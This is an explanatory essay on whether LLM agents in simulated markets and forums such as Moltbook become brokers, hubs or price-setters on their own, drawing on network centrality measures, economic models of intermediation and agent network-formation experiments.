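# Do LLM agents become brokers, hubs and price-setters on their own?

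## What is a broker, and when has one emerged on its own?

A large language model (LLM) agent is a program that uses a language model to take actions as well as answer questions. It takes a step, observes the effect and uses what it observed to choose the next step. According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), the program consists of the model and a "harness" of ordinary code that writes the model's prompts, calls outside tools, tracks the task's progress and repeats the cycle without a person steering it. With the right tools, an agent can browse the web, run code, write to another agent or place an order.

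Researchers also put many agents together and watch what the group does. In a multi-agent simulation, each agent has its own prompt and usually its own memory, and one agent's output becomes part of another's input. In a well-known early case, Park and colleagues (2023) simulated a town where 25 agents kept daily routines and organised a Valentine's Day party together. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025) lists role specialisation among the behaviours that appeared in that town. Other populations are far larger, and no experimenter controls them. Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum for AI agents, opened on January 28, 2026 and reported more than 1.5 million sign-ups by February 2. In *Let There Be Claws*, Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026) studied its first twelve days. They warn that weak checks on accounts make it unclear which accounts people were operating.

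In populations of LLM agents, some may become intermediaries that pass on news, resell goods or set the price the others follow, without being assigned the role. Whether this happens depends a good deal on how we define "broker" and "on its own".

### Four roles in one market

Suppose twenty agents trade hours of computing time. Most belong to a northern group, and a few to a southern group with its own channel. Agent K has contacts in both. When a southern buyer needs hours, K forwards the request north and carries the offer back, and the seller then delivers directly to the buyer. K is a broker because it connects two parties without owning what they exchange.

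Agent M buys a hundred hours from a northern seller at 8 credits each and resells them at 10. M is a middleman because it buys the hours itself and is stuck with them if no buyer turns up. Both K and M are intermediaries, meaning that other agents' trades or messages pass through them, but only M has money at risk.

Agent H is a hub because it exchanges messages with nine others, in a market where most agents have three or four contacts. Its contacts can also reach one another by other routes, so every offer would still reach everyone if H went silent. Agent P, the largest seller, has two customers and forwards nothing, but when it raises its price from 10 credits to 11, the other sellers follow within the day. P is a price-setter, a term that covers both an agent whose price changes others follow and one whose size lets it move the market price.

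A single agent can combine these roles. For example, M might grow until its resale price became the market price. But each role needs its own evidence. A researcher who only counts messages will find H but could miss P entirely. The price series alone could be enough to find P, but it doesn't show who talks to whom.

The sociologist Ronald Burt calls a gap like the one between the northern and southern groups a structural hole. He defines it as a "separation between non-redundant contacts" (quoted in Latora, Nicosia and Panzarasa, 2012, *Social cohesion, structural holes, and a tale of two measures*). Two contacts are redundant if they know each other and so tend to bring the same news. Burt expects an agent beside a hole to gain by hearing more varied information and by being able to control what each side learns about the other. *Network Structure of Advantage* (2012), a draft chapter on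 the same theory, adds two more advantages: timing and arbitrage, the latter being the chance to profit from a difference between two places.

Latora and colleagues trace two ways of using such a position to the sociologist Georg Simmel. The third party can bring the other two together or profit from keeping them apart. K could introduce the southern buyer to the northern seller and step aside, or keep relaying between them and play one side's demands against the other's. The two policies look identical in a network diagram on the first day but quite different a week later.

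### Measuring a position

To measure positions, a researcher turns a log of messages or trades into a network, with one node for each agent and one link for each pair that interacts. *Zoo of Centralities* (Shvydun, 2025) catalogues more than 300 ways to score the nodes. Studies of brokers and hubs mostly use three of them.

Degree is the number of links an agent has, *k*. Dividing by the largest possible number makes networks of different sizes comparable:

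$$C_D(i) = \frac{k_i}{n-1}$$

where *n* is the number of agents. Degree finds hubs.

Betweenness centrality measures how often an agent lies on the shortest route between two others:

$$C_B(v) = \frac{2}{(n-1)(n-2)} \sum_{s<t} \frac{\sigma_{st}(v)}{\sigma_{st}}$$

The sum runs over all pairs of other agents *s* and *t*. The denominator, σ*st*, counts the shortest paths between them, and the numerator counts those that pass through *v*. If a pair has two shortest paths and one passes through *v*, that pair adds 1/2 to the sum. The factor in front divides the sum by the number of pairs, so the result lies between 0 and 1.

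Burt's constraint looks only at an agent's own contacts and at how far they are tied up with each other:

$$C(i) = \sum_{j} \Big( p_{ij} + \sum_{q} p_{iq}\,p_{qj} \Big)^2$$

Here *p* with subscripts *i* and *j* is the share of *i*'s interaction that goes to *j*. The inner sum adds the share that reaches *j* through a mutual contact *q*. Constraint is high when an agent's contacts talk a lot among themselves, and a low value indicates that the agent spans a structural hole.

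A network of five agents illustrates both measures. A and B share a link, C and D share a link, and X has a link to all four. The four agents other than X form six pairs. A and B reach each other directly, as do C and D, but the other four pairs (A–C, A–D, B–C and B–D) can reach each other only through X, so X's betweenness is 4/6, or 0.67. For the constraint, each contact accounts for a quarter of X's interaction directly and another eighth through its partner (a quarter times a half). The total of three eighths, squared, is 0.14, and summing over the four contacts gives 0.56. In a pure star, where X's four contacts have no links among themselves, X's constraint would be 0.25. A, whose only two contacts are linked to each other, has a constraint of 0.95.

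If A and C start talking, they no longer need X to reach each other. A can now reach D as easily through C as through X, and B can reach C as easily through A, so X gets only half a point for each of those pairs. The only shortest path between B and D still runs through X, so that pair still counts for a full point. The total falls from 4 to 2, and X's betweenness from 0.67 to 0.33, even though X has lost no links and done nothing differently.

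| Measure for X | Original network | After A and C link up |
|---|---|---|
| Degree | 4 | 4 |
| Betweenness centrality | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Burt's constraint | 0.56 | 0.64 |

A broker's position depends on links that it does not control. Any two of its contacts can weaken that position by talking to each other, which leaves the broker's degree unchanged. This is one reason to take seriously the description of brokerage as "a fragile relationship" in *Stabilizing brokerage* (Golub, Stovel and Meyersson Milgrom, 2011).

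Rivals also weaken a broker's position. If a sixth agent linked to A, B, C and D, X would share all four of its pairs, and its raw total would again drop from 4 to 2. Bruggeman (2018), in *The Strength of Varying Tie Strength*, includes this competition in a version of betweenness that ignores paths of more than two links, on the ground that "second-hand brokerage" brings little benefit. This restriction seems sensible for agents that pass on summaries, since a message retold four times may be worth little to an agent in the middle of the chain. Betweenness over the whole network is still the better guide to what would break if an agent failed.

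The difference between hubs and brokers appears in data from Moltbook. Price and colleagues ranked agents there by degree and by betweenness, and only four appeared in both top tens. The agent with the highest betweenness was not in the top ten for degree, and an agent that tied for first on degree had about a twelfth of that agent's betweenness. However, two agents are linked in this network if they ever posted on the same board. A high betweenness score therefore identifies an agent that posted on boards with few other posters in common, but it does not show that the agent carried anything between them.

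The same reservation applies to every measure of position. Betweenness counts routes that messages could take. X might sit on four of six routes and never forward a message. It might also buy goods and pass them on, which would make it a middleman. We can tell what X did only by reading the contents of the log. These measures don't capture price-setting, which concerns the order in which prices move.

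Constraint is undefined for an agent without contacts. *Collaboration for the Bioeconomy* (2026), a study of Swedish innovation networks, switched to a two-step betweenness measure partly for that reason. Price and colleagues instead define the constraint of an isolated agent as zero. Under that convention, ranking agents from least to most constrained would put isolated agents first, as if they were the best brokers.

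### Five types of broker

Betweenness treats all pairs alike, but it often matters whom a broker connects. In *Structures of Mediation*, Gould and Fernandez (1989) divide the population into groups and classify each act of brokerage by the groups involved, which gives five possible combinations. A node *v* is a broker between *a* and *b* when *a* has a link to *v*, *v* has a link to *b*, and *a* has no direct link to *b* (Butts, R manual page *brokerage*, 2024).

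| Type | Groups of sender → broker → receiver | What the broker does |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | 1 → 1 → 1 | Relays between two members of its own group |
| Itinerant broker, or consultant | 1 → 2 → 1 | Relays, as an outsider, between two members of one group |
| Gatekeeper | 1 → 2 → 2 | Controls what reaches its own group from outside |
| Representative | 1 → 1 → 2 | Carries its own group's messages out |
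| Liaison | 1 → 2 → 3 | Joins two groups and belongs to neither |

In the original five-agent network, X brokers four pairs in two directions, which makes eight acts of brokerage. The type of brokerage depends on how the agents are divided into teams, even when the links stay the same. If A and B form one team, C and D form another, and X belongs to neither, X is a liaison in all eight acts. If X joins A and B's team, it is a representative in four and a gatekeeper in four. If all five agents are on one team, X is a coordinator in all eight.

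The groups therefore have to reflect real differences, such as different owners, tasks or underlying models. Hanneman and Riddle warn in LibreTexts' *Brokerage* that any division of a connected population, even a random one, will produce "brokers". In their example, two organisations did most of the connecting between three sectors, but neither had a profile very different from chance. Group size also distorts the counts. *A Weighted and Normalized Gould–Fernandez brokerage measure* (Zádor, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with one group of three and another of ten. A member of the smaller group has up to 20 chances to act as representative and only two to act as coordinator, so a raw count would exaggerate its tendency to act as representative.

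The gatekeeper and the representative are probably the types of broker to watch among LLM agents. A company's purchasing agent that filters every outside offer is a gatekeeper, even if its designers don't call it one.

### Four ways to end up in the middle

An agent's position in the middle of a network does not show how it got there, because at least four different histories can produce the same network. LLM simulations produce recognisable social patterns quite easily, and these patterns also change with the choice of model, the wording of prompts and the information that agents receive. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) concludes from this that the appearance of a pattern does not identify the rule that produced it.

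The designer may have written the role into the prompt. MetaGPT, a system for writing software, assigns its agents engineering jobs, and ChatDev simulates a software company. *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?* (El Kandoussi, 2026) cites both as systems that prescribe roles. When a prompt tells an agent to pass requests from sales to engineering, a high brokerage score shows only that the agent followed its instructions. Less obvious wording, such as introducing one agent as "a well-connected trader", can have the same effect.

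An experimenter can make an agent a broker through the network alone, without instructing it to act as one. If four agents can write only to X, X has a betweenness of 1 before anyone sends a message. Restricting tools has the same effect: if only one agent can query the price list, the others have to ask that agent for prices. Such experiments can show how an agent behaves as a broker, for instance whether it forwards messages faithfully or withholds some, but they cannot show that agents create the position themselves.

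In the third history, agents choose their own contacts, but the rules reward being in between. For example, the market may pay a finder's fee for every match, or the platform may show popular agents first. The agents' choices and the resulting role are real, but the role arises mostly because of the reward. The boundary is blurred, since every market rewards something, and a price gap between two places makes resale profitable even without a rule about resale. A workable test is whether the reward attaches to the role itself, as a finder's fee does, or to a general aim such as profit, which agents could also pursue by producing more or bargaining harder.

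A role emerges spontaneously in the full sense only when it arises among interchangeable agents that were free to act otherwise. Agents are interchangeable if they have the same model, prompt, tools and starting stock. They are free to act otherwise if other contacts and trades are open to all of them and would serve them about as well. If a lasting difference between the agents still appears, their initial symmetry has broken, and the agent that takes the role should change from run to run. If the same agent takes it every time, something about that agent or its place in the setup was different from the start.

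A broker's role must be lasting. An agent that relays one message has brokered once, but it holds the role only if the other agents keep sending their business through it. LLM agents may not meet this requirement by default. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026) argues that an LLM agent's role is "a *computational function activated by task context*", because an agent can switch freely from architect to analyst. On that view, fixed roles would be the exception.

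The other three histories still matter under the strict standard. Deployed agents will mostly work under prompts, permissions and payment rules that somebody chose, and a gatekeeper can do damage whether or not it arose spontaneously. The role's origin does affect the remedy, because removing a finder's fee will end a role that the fee created but may not end one that arose spontaneously.

### Hard cases

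Real studies rarely fit one history cleanly. El Kandoussi had agents discuss a project under a two-line prompt that gave each agent its own nickname and those of the others. The agents' behavioural profiles had an average similarity of 0.56 in groups that mixed different models and 0.85 in groups of copies of a single model, on a scale where 1 means the same mix of behaviours. Nobody assigned roles in either condition. Agents that run on different models are not interchangeable, though, and the comparison suggests that much of the variety came from the models themselves. Interaction mattered too, since agents working alone displayed almost none of these behaviours. The variety in the mixed groups therefore emerged from the group, but only partly through symmetry breaking.

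In *OpenLife* (2026), six agents talked over the messaging service Discord. One became a hub that was addressed most often, and a different agent, which the paper labels "the connector", addressed others most often. An agent can write to many others without connecting them, so the label should not count as evidence of brokerage. The researchers also changed the setup several times during the run. They concede that they cannot cleanly separate emergence from the effect of one of those changes when explaining the growth in self-initiated messages, and the same doubt applies to the social roles.

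An agent can also become central only because it moved first. Suppose that ten identical agents may contact anyone, one happens to post before the rest, the others reply, and a month later it is still the hub. If chance decided the order and later agents could just as easily have written to each other, the role is spontaneous. Because the agents are identical, only chance could decide which one became the hub, and the tendency of well-connected agents to attract further links (preferential attachment) could then keep it central. The role is not spontaneous if the harness always calls agent 1 first, which favours that agent, or if newcomers see only the oldest posts, which rewards early arrival. El Kandoussi guarded against the scheduling problem by repeating 21 runs with the order of the agents shuffled.

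The first-mover question is much harder to settle on a live platform. On Moltbook, the earliest quarter of posting agents received an average of 1,692 upvotes each, against 1.9 for the latest quarter. Price and colleagues say only that this is consistent with preferential attachment. Their caution is justified because early accounts had more time to collect votes and faced less competition, and they may also have been promoted by the platform or run by more skilled operators. Upvotes measure attention, so even a clean result would tell us about something closer to hubs than to brokers.

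A shared message board connects all the agents that post on it, without any agent acting as a broker. If a researcher draws a link between any two agents that posted on the same board, a board with 100 posters creates 4,950 links. One general board on Moltbook had this effect on a much larger scale. The network of 10,191 posting agents had about 32 million links, even though 88% of those agents had posted on only one board. Such a network has hardly any gaps for a broker to bridge. When Price and colleagues left out every board with more than 100 members, the remaining 804 agents fell into 99 separate communities.

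It is better to give the board its own node. *Two-Mode Brokerage in Policy Networks* does something similar for water policy in California, where organisations meet through the policy institutions they take part in. Drawn this way, the Moltbook network has an obvious intermediary, the board, but people built it as infrastructure, and no agent has emerged as a broker. If one agent began to summarise the board for the others and they stopped reading it themselves, their information would pass through that agent. It would be a broker that emerged on its own if no prompt, permission or payment had put it in that position.

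## Why might intermediaries appear among software agents, and why might they not?

An agent that summarises a message board, relays offers or resells computing time will keep its users only if they are better off with it than without it. Economists and network scientists have proposed several reasons why a go-between might meet this condition. Their models mostly describe traders who correctly work out their own advantage, which LLM agents may not do. The models also differ on which agent becomes the go-between and whether it would lose that position if communication were easy.

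### Finding a partner

Much of the economic theory starts from *Middlemen* (Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1987), which models a market where buyers and sellers can trade directly or through middlemen. Meetings take time, and middlemen neither produce the good nor use it. They can only make trade faster, so in this model they do business only if they meet buyers faster than sellers do. A seller who sells to a middleman gives up the chance of meeting a buyer directly, but accepts because the middleman's better chance of finding one creates a gain they can share.

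The same logic sets a limit on what a broker can charge. Suppose a buyer values an hour of computing at 14 credits and providing it costs the seller 8, so that a trade creates a surplus of 6. Searching alone, the two find each other with probability 0.3, which makes the expected surplus 1.8. Through a broker the probability is 0.8 and the expected surplus 4.8. The broker can therefore charge the pair up to 3 credits per attempted match before they would do better alone. If it collects only when the match succeeds, the ceiling is 3.75, because it then earns nothing from one attempt in five. In general the ceiling per attempt is

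$$F_{\max} = S\,(p_B - p_D)$$

where *S* is the surplus, *p* with subscript *B* is the chance of a match through the broker, and *p* with subscript *D* is the chance by direct search.

| Chance of a match by direct search | Expected surplus without the broker | Highest fee per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| 0.7 | 4.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 4.8 | 0 |

The actual fee may be well below the ceiling. A second broker with the same contacts would push the fee down towards the cost of making a match. If that cost exceeds the ceiling, no broker will make the match.

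An agent can also become an intermediary by bargaining well. In *Intermediation as Rent Extraction* (Farboodi, Jarosch and Menzio, 2017), traders with more bargaining power become intermediaries because they can extract more from the others. An LLM agent that runs on a stronger model than its neighbours might likewise buy cheaply from weak bargainers and resell at a good price. The market would then have a middleman but might be no better at bringing buyers and sellers together. To tell whether a middleman improves trade or only extracts rent, an experimenter would have to compare the number of worthwhile trades with and without it.

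### Vouching for quality

Finding a seller doesn't help much if the buyer can't judge the quality of the goods. Suppose half the sellers of cleaned datasets do careful work that costs them 7 credits and is worth 10 to a buyer, while the other half do sloppy work that costs 1 and is worth 2. A buyer who can't tell them apart will pay at most the average value, 6. Careful sellers can't cover their costs at that price, so they leave, and buyers who realise this will offer no more than 2. Economists call this adverse selection. An agent that can test datasets could restore the trade in careful work by buying it at 7 and reselling it at up to 10. *Middlemen as Experts* (Biglaiser, 1993) shows that a middleman can improve welfare in every equilibrium of a fairly general bargaining model with adverse selection.

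Buyers also have to believe the tester. If it passed off a sloppy dataset as careful work, it would make 9 credits on the sale instead of 3. The extra 6 credits equal its margin on two honest sales, so honesty is more profitable only if getting caught would lose it more than two later sales. Buyers must therefore be able to recognise the agent and remember what it sold them. Reputations can't form among agents that start each round with an empty memory and a new name.

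More accurate testing doesn't always help the market, either. In Biglaiser and Li (2018), *Middlemen*, sellers choose how much effort to put into quality, and they make the least effort when the middleman's test is perfect or when there are many middlemen. The middleman sees each seller before the buyers do, so if its test is perfect, buyers assume that any seller who approaches them directly has failed it, and they refuse to deal. Because the seller can't sell to anyone else, the middleman can offer a price that leaves no reward for effort. When there are many middlemen, a seller whom all of them have turned down looks just as bad to buyers.

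Used-car dealers combine these advantages. *Intermediaries in Decentralized Markets* fits a search-and-bargaining model to used-car sales and attributes dealers' higher prices to better cars, better matching and greater bargaining power. In its simulations, dealers took more from each sale than private sellers did, but policies that cut the dealers' advantages still made searching harder and lowered overall welfare.

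### Getting ahead by being ahead

Preferential attachment requires no advantage in speed, testing or bargaining. Barabási and Albert proposed the best-known model of it in 1999. The network grows one node at a time, and each newcomer links to existing nodes with a probability that is typically proportional to the links they already have:

$$p_i = \frac{k_i}{\sum_j k_j}$$

If new agents choose whom to link to with probability proportional to the number of links each existing agent has, an early lead tends to sustain itself. For example, suppose nine agents each have a single link to a tenth, the hub. The hub has nine of the 18 link ends, so an eleventh agent that makes one link will choose the hub with probability 1/2 and any particular one of the others with probability 1/18. If it chooses the hub, the twelfth agent will also choose the hub with probability 1/2. In the long run, a few agents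 have very many links and most have few.

This theory explains hubs, but whether a hub is also a broker depends on how many links each newcomer makes. If each makes one link, only one route connects any two agents, so the hub will be a broker for many of them. If each makes three, messages can often go around the hub.

Goyal and Vega-Redondo (2005), in a draft of *Structural holes in social networks*, object that the attachment rule doesn't explain why a newcomer and a well-connected older agent would want to link to each other. They suggest that the older agent wants to earn income as an intermediary, and the newcomer wants to pay as few intermediaries as possible. Software agents may link for a more mundane reason, such as a directory that lists popular agents first.

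### Choosing links for profit

Goyal and Vega-Redondo's own model starts with identical agents that choose their links deliberately. It rests on these assumptions:

- Any two agents can trade for a surplus of 1, provided that a chain of links connects them.
- A link forms only if both agents want it, and each of them then pays a cost *c*.
- Two agents with a direct link split their surplus equally.
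- Two agents without one share the surplus equally with every essential agent between them, meaning every agent that lies on all the paths from one to the other. Agents that the pair can route around earn nothing, because competing paths undercut each other.
- Two agents can agree to link to each other and drop other links in the same move.
- An agent can have any number of links.

Agent *i*'s payoff is then

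$$\Pi_i = \sum_{j} \frac{1}{e(i,j)+2} + \sum_{j<k} \frac{I_i(j,k)}{e(j,k)+2} - \eta_i\,c$$

Here *e* is the number of essential agents between a pair, *I* equals 1 if agent *i* is one of them and 0 otherwise, and η is the number of links *i* has. The first sum is what *i* earns from its own trades with everyone it can reach, and the second is what it earns from other agents' trades.

In a large population of *n* agents, if *c* lies between 1/6 and 1/2, the only stable network is a star, with one agent linked to all the others and no other links. If *c* lies between 1/2 and 1/2 + (*n* − 2)/6, the star is still stable, but so is a network with no links, because a first link would earn each partner only 1/2, which is less than *c*. At higher costs, no links form.

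With twenty agents and a link cost of 0.4, the agent at the centre earns 9.5 from its own 19 trades and 57 from a one-third share of the 171 trades between the others. After paying 7.6 for its links, it keeps 58.9. Each outer agent keeps 6.1, so the centre ends up with nearly ten times the income of agents that were identical to it at the start. The outer agents accept this because a direct link between two of them would cost each one 0.4 and only raise its share of a single trade from 1/3 to 1/2, a gain of 1/6.

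A ring, where everyone has two neighbours and nobody is essential, can fail because two agents on opposite sides can link up, drop one old link each, and so turn the ring into a line with themselves in the middle. Each must trust the other to drop the old link. In the same draft, Goyal and Vega-Redondo show that large rings survive if each partner can go back on the deal and keep its old link, though they argue that the occasional loss of a link would still lead from rings to stars.

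Limiting the number of links changes the result more drastically. With a low limit, no agent can serve the whole population, so chains become long and distant agents link to each other to avoid paying many intermediaries. *Structural holes in social networks* (Goyal and Vega-Redondo, 2007) finds that a ring then emerges in which everyone earns the same, whereas its 2005 draft predicted well-connected local hubs. In the twenty-agent example, each member of a ring would earn 8.7, for a total of 174, compared with 174.8 for the star. The limit therefore barely lowers total earnings but removes nearly all of the centre's extra income.

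Whether a star forms also depends on what agents can see and what they want. In *Bridging Network Gaps Under Limited Perception*, Cabau and Tenev (2026) model agents that care only about their share of the essential positions in the part of the network they can see. When everyone sees the whole network, at most one agent in a stable network has a positive payoff. When agents see only their direct contacts, several can believe they are the centre. In a line of five, each of the three inner agents believes it is the hub of a small star and has no reason to look further. LLM agents often see little beyond their own messages, so several local brokers may be more likely than a single global one. Cabau and Tenev also cite simulations by Buskens and van de Rijt (2008), based on Burt's constraint, in which nobody kept a structural advantage in the long run.

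Rubí-Barceló points out in *Structural holes and densely connected communities* that real social networks consist of dense communities with loose connections between them, rather than stars. *Structural holes in social networks with exogenous cliques* starts from such groups and finds that agents who bridge them do not survive under Goyal and Vega-Redondo's conditions. These bridging agents survive only if agents have fewer ways to rearrange their links, and only where they connect small groups to the rest. Companies' teams of agents, whose members all talk to one another, are more like these groups than like twenty unattached traders.

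### If talk is cheap

All of these theories except preferential attachment require some friction between the parties, and LLM agents might remove much of it. *The Agentic Economy* (Rothschild, Mobius and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a customer who stays with her tax preparer because explaining her finances to a new one is a nuisance. An assistant agent could explain them to any number of firms. If every customer had such an agent and every firm had one to answer it, the agents could find each other and negotiate in ordinary language. The paper argues that platforms such as Amazon and Expedia would then, in principle, no longer be necessary as go-betweens.

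The models above support this. If direct search reaches 0.8, the broker's fee falls to zero. In the star, outer agents start to bypass the centre once a link costs less than 1/6 of the surplus from a trade. If the surplus is 6 credits, that threshold is 1 credit, and a short exchange of messages may well cost less. Software agents could easily fall into the small range of costs where the star is not stable, even though Goyal and Vega-Redondo describe their star as stable over practically the entire range.

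*The Emergence of Market Structure* (Farboodi, Jarosch and Shimer, 2022) reaches the opposite conclusion using a different model. Identical traders choose how often to contact others, and more frequent contact costs more. If they all chose the same rate, a trader with a slightly higher rate could profit by buying from the others and reselling, and one with a slightly lower rate could save on contacts and let the others search. Both would do better than a trader who kept the common rate, so the traders choose different rates, and those with the most contacts become middlemen. When each extra contact costs the same and the number of contacts is not capped, the distribution of contact rates has a long tail. Far into the tail, doubling the contact rate cuts the share of traders above it to a quarter. If intermediation is prohibited in the model, all traders choose the same rate.

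The middlemen in this model survive even when the cost of a contact is close to zero. Everyone makes more contacts, but some traders still make far more than others, and a single change in one trader's taste for the asset sets off more than four trades on average. However, the traders meet at random and cannot look up who wants to buy, which a good directory would let them do. For software agents, knowing whom to contact may therefore matter more than the cost of sending a message.

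Some work also remains after a buyer and seller have found each other. Rothschild and colleagues concede that intermediaries help with discovery, check suppliers, sort out problems and benefit from scale, and a traveller may still want someone to settle a dispute or provide insurance. Suppose that direct search and the broker both reach 0.8, but a quarter of the sellers found directly never deliver, so those trades create no surplus. Direct search is then worth 3.6, while a broker that screens out and replaces the bad sellers is still worth 4.8 and can charge up to 1.2. But Rothschild and colleagues also expect fierce competition between intermediaries, since switching would be easy, so the work may survive without being very profitable.

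Attention is a harder case. The same researchers expect it to become less scarce, because an assistant can deal with millions of businesses, and they expect good human feedback to become the scarce resource. This seems right for sending requests but doubtful for reading the answers. An agent that asks a thousand sellers for a quote must process a thousand replies, and a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. Another agent that has already read the replies could sell it a shortlist.

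Agents also need a way to allocate scarce resources such as computing time. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, observes that agents now have protocols for tools, payment and identity, but none for allocation. Direct bargaining can miss worthwhile trades. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation and the possible valuations overlap, no voluntary and truthful procedure can secure every worthwhile trade without a subsidy. Aldridge concludes that agents need some centralised mechanism to recover the lost trades.

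This is a better argument for a marketplace than for a broker. A broker between one buyer and one seller is subject to the same theorem, but an auction that pools many buyers and sellers can limit the loss to one trade of almost no value. A set of rules can run the auction, so no agent has to emerge to do it. Aldridge also describes a well-known experiment in which simulated traders bid at random, subject only to a ban on loss-making trades, and came close to the efficiency of human traders. A good auction may therefore leave even a clever middleman little to improve.

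Easier communication may also only replace one kind of intermediary with another. In *Middlemen versus Market Makers* (Rust and Hall, 2003), traders choose between middlemen, whose prices they can discover only through costly search, and market makers, who post their prices publicly. According to Aldridge, an automated market maker is worth its cost while trading partners are scarce, but once enough traders arrive, they can quote prices to each other. In *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance*, Jurcys and Fenwick (2026) expect agents that negotiate copyright licenses to lower transaction costs but also to miscoordinate, conflict and collude. They propose institutional supervision, which would create a new role for a third party.

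Together, the replies make a good case that checking, filtering and allocation will still be needed. They give much weaker support for the claim that one LLM agent among many will take on this work unasked, because a platform or an auction could also do it.

### What an experiment has to contain

A simulation can easily fail to produce a broker simply because a broker has nothing to do in it. Some agents must have goods or information that others want, and direct search must often fail to connect them. In the fee example, the gap between 0.3 and 0.8 must exist and be worth more than the broker's own costs. A free and accurate directory closes the gap, as does a common board if everyone reads all of it. To test for certification, an experimenter needs goods of uneven quality and an agent with some way to learn about them that others lack or find expensive.

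To act on the opportunity, agents must also be free to choose partners, forward offers, buy goods for resale and keep the margin. If the experiment is meant to test whether intermediaries emerge spontaneously, no agent should start with an advantage, but agents must be able to become different by building up contacts, stock or knowledge. Agents may never notice the opportunity if they can see only their own two conversations, but if they can see everything, they may all try to take it and compete the fee away.

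Whether a broker appears depends partly on the cost of links. With twenty agents and a surplus of 6 credits for each pair, Goyal and Vega-Redondo's star, which has a broker at its centre, requires a link to cost each partner more than 1 credit. Above 3 credits, the agents may never make a first link. If each agent can have only two or three partners, their result gives reason to expect a ring without a broker, so the absence of a broker would confirm the theory.

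A lasting broker also takes time to emerge. Agents can build reputations only if they deal with each other repeatedly and keep their names and memories. Preferential attachment occurs only if newcomers can tell which agents are already popular.

To test whether agents take up brokerage because it shortens search, an experimenter could run the same market twice, changing only the success rate of direct search from 30% to 80%. If they do, brokers should appear in the first run and be rare or short-lived in the second. If brokers are equally common in both, the cause is probably something else, such as bargaining skill, early popularity or a habit of the language model.

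## Do hubs form when agents choose whom to talk to?

When researchers show a language model a network and ask it whom to connect to, it usually picks someone who already has many links. Moltbook, the forum for AI agents, also has hubs. It is less clear how much of this comes from the agents' own choices, because in every case somebody else decided which partners an agent could see.

### Picking from a list

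In *Network Formation and Dynamics Among Multi-LLMs*, Papachristou and Yuan (2024) grew networks of 200 nodes from scratch. Each time a node joined, they gave a language model a list of the existing nodes and their neighbours and asked whom the newcomer should connect with. The prompt did not label the popular nodes, but the model could identify them by counting neighbours. Random choice would give the best-connected 10% of nodes 10% of the new links, and every model tested gave them a larger share. This preference for well-connected nodes was weakest in GPT-3.5 and stronger in newer models such as GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Describing the setting as a school, a workplace or a community changed little.

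The paper also fits power laws to the finished networks, taking the share of nodes with *d* links to be proportional to *d* to the power −γ. A larger γ means fewer hubs, because the share falls faster as *d* grows. Papachristou and Yuan interpret a larger γ in the school setting as a sign of fewer central nodes, but they interpret the larger γ of newer models as a sign of more hub formation. Because these interpretations conflict, the agents' choices of whom to link to are better evidence than the exponents.

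A second test in the same paper started with 50 nodes in two clusters, with a 50% chance of a link between two nodes in the same cluster and a 10% chance between clusters. The models tended to link nodes that already had neighbours in common, which network scientists call triadic closure. Once two neighbours of a broker are linked, they no longer need the broker to connect them, just as A and C bypassed X in the five-agent example. Triadic closure therefore threatens brokers within a cluster more than brokers between clusters, because most of the new links stayed within one cluster.

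How much the models favored popular nodes also depended on the setting. In Papachristou and Yuan's tests on real networks, the models put shared acquaintances and similarity ahead of popularity among Facebook friends, but in a company network they often linked employees to managers.

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *Homophily-Induced Emergence of Biased Structures in LLM-Based Multi-Agent AI Systems*, grew networks to 1,500 members by adding newcomers. Each newcomer saw a random sample of 10 or 50 members, with their numbers of links, and had to choose a fixed number of them, between two and five. The resulting networks looked more like the result of a crude rule, always choosing the best-connected members on offer, than of classical preferential attachment. For example, a newcomer picking one of four members with 7, 6, 4 and 2 links would choose the first with probability 7/19, or 37%,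 under classical preferential attachment, but every time under the cruder rule.

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert think the models may have favored popular members because popularity was the only information they had. Their next experiment supports this: when they gave every member one more attribute, such as age group, religious practice or political orientation, the models began to weigh popularity against similarity. Political orientation had the strongest effect, and gender and education the weakest. For nearly every attribute, GPT-4o Mini linked members almost exclusively to others in the same group. Models therefore seem to rely on popularity when they know little else about their options.

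Groups that keep to themselves leave gaps that a broker could fill. However, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert examined how far the groups mixed but did not examine which members connected them. The agents in both studies were also very simple. Each model call made one decision for a newcomer, the agents exchanged no messages about the task, and popular members could not decline a link.

### Pitches and grants

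Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs*, gave agents a task and let the receiving side decide. Each agent held one of five snippets of text relevant to a question. In the first task, the agents pooled evidence to answer questions about facts in old books. In the second, they debated questions such as whether language apps can make a learner fluent, and could challenge each other's arguments before settling on an answer. The design should force agents to consult each other, though perhaps less than intended, because in the paper's only example of the first task, a single snippet contains the whole answer.

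The agents belong to two types, R and B, which differ in their language model or in the role their prompt assigns. A run starts with two unconnected agents of each type and lasts 100 steps. At each step a program called the administrator draws one of three events:

| Event | Probability | Pitches |
|---|---|---|
| A new agent reaches out | 25% | Three, from the new agent to existing agents |
| Existing agents approach a new agent | 25% | Three, from existing agents to the new one |
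| No new agent arrives | 50% | Three, between existing agents |

Half the steps add an agent, so a run with these settings ends with about 54 agents, although the abstract speaks of 100.

A pitch is a paragraph that tries to persuade the receiver to collaborate. The receiver also sees the sender's snippet, role and model name. The receiver can refuse, or grant the sender up to 100 tokens of text, up to three extra rounds of conversation and a level of reasoning effort from 0 to 3. These three amounts become the weight of the link. The administrator puts them on a common scale, then adjusts them so that the links gain a total of one unit of each per step. For example, if three senders receive 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4 for tokens, their links gain 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25.

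Zhang and Krishnamurthy measure a type's influence by dividing what it sends by what it receives:

$$I(R) = \frac{D_{\text{out}}(R)}{D_{\text{in}}(R)}$$

The ratio divides the total weight that receivers give to senders of type R by the total weight on links that lead to type R. A value above 1 means that agents of that type are heard more than they listen. The ratio is a poor measure of brokerage because an agent that passed on everything it received would score about 1, however much the others depended on it.

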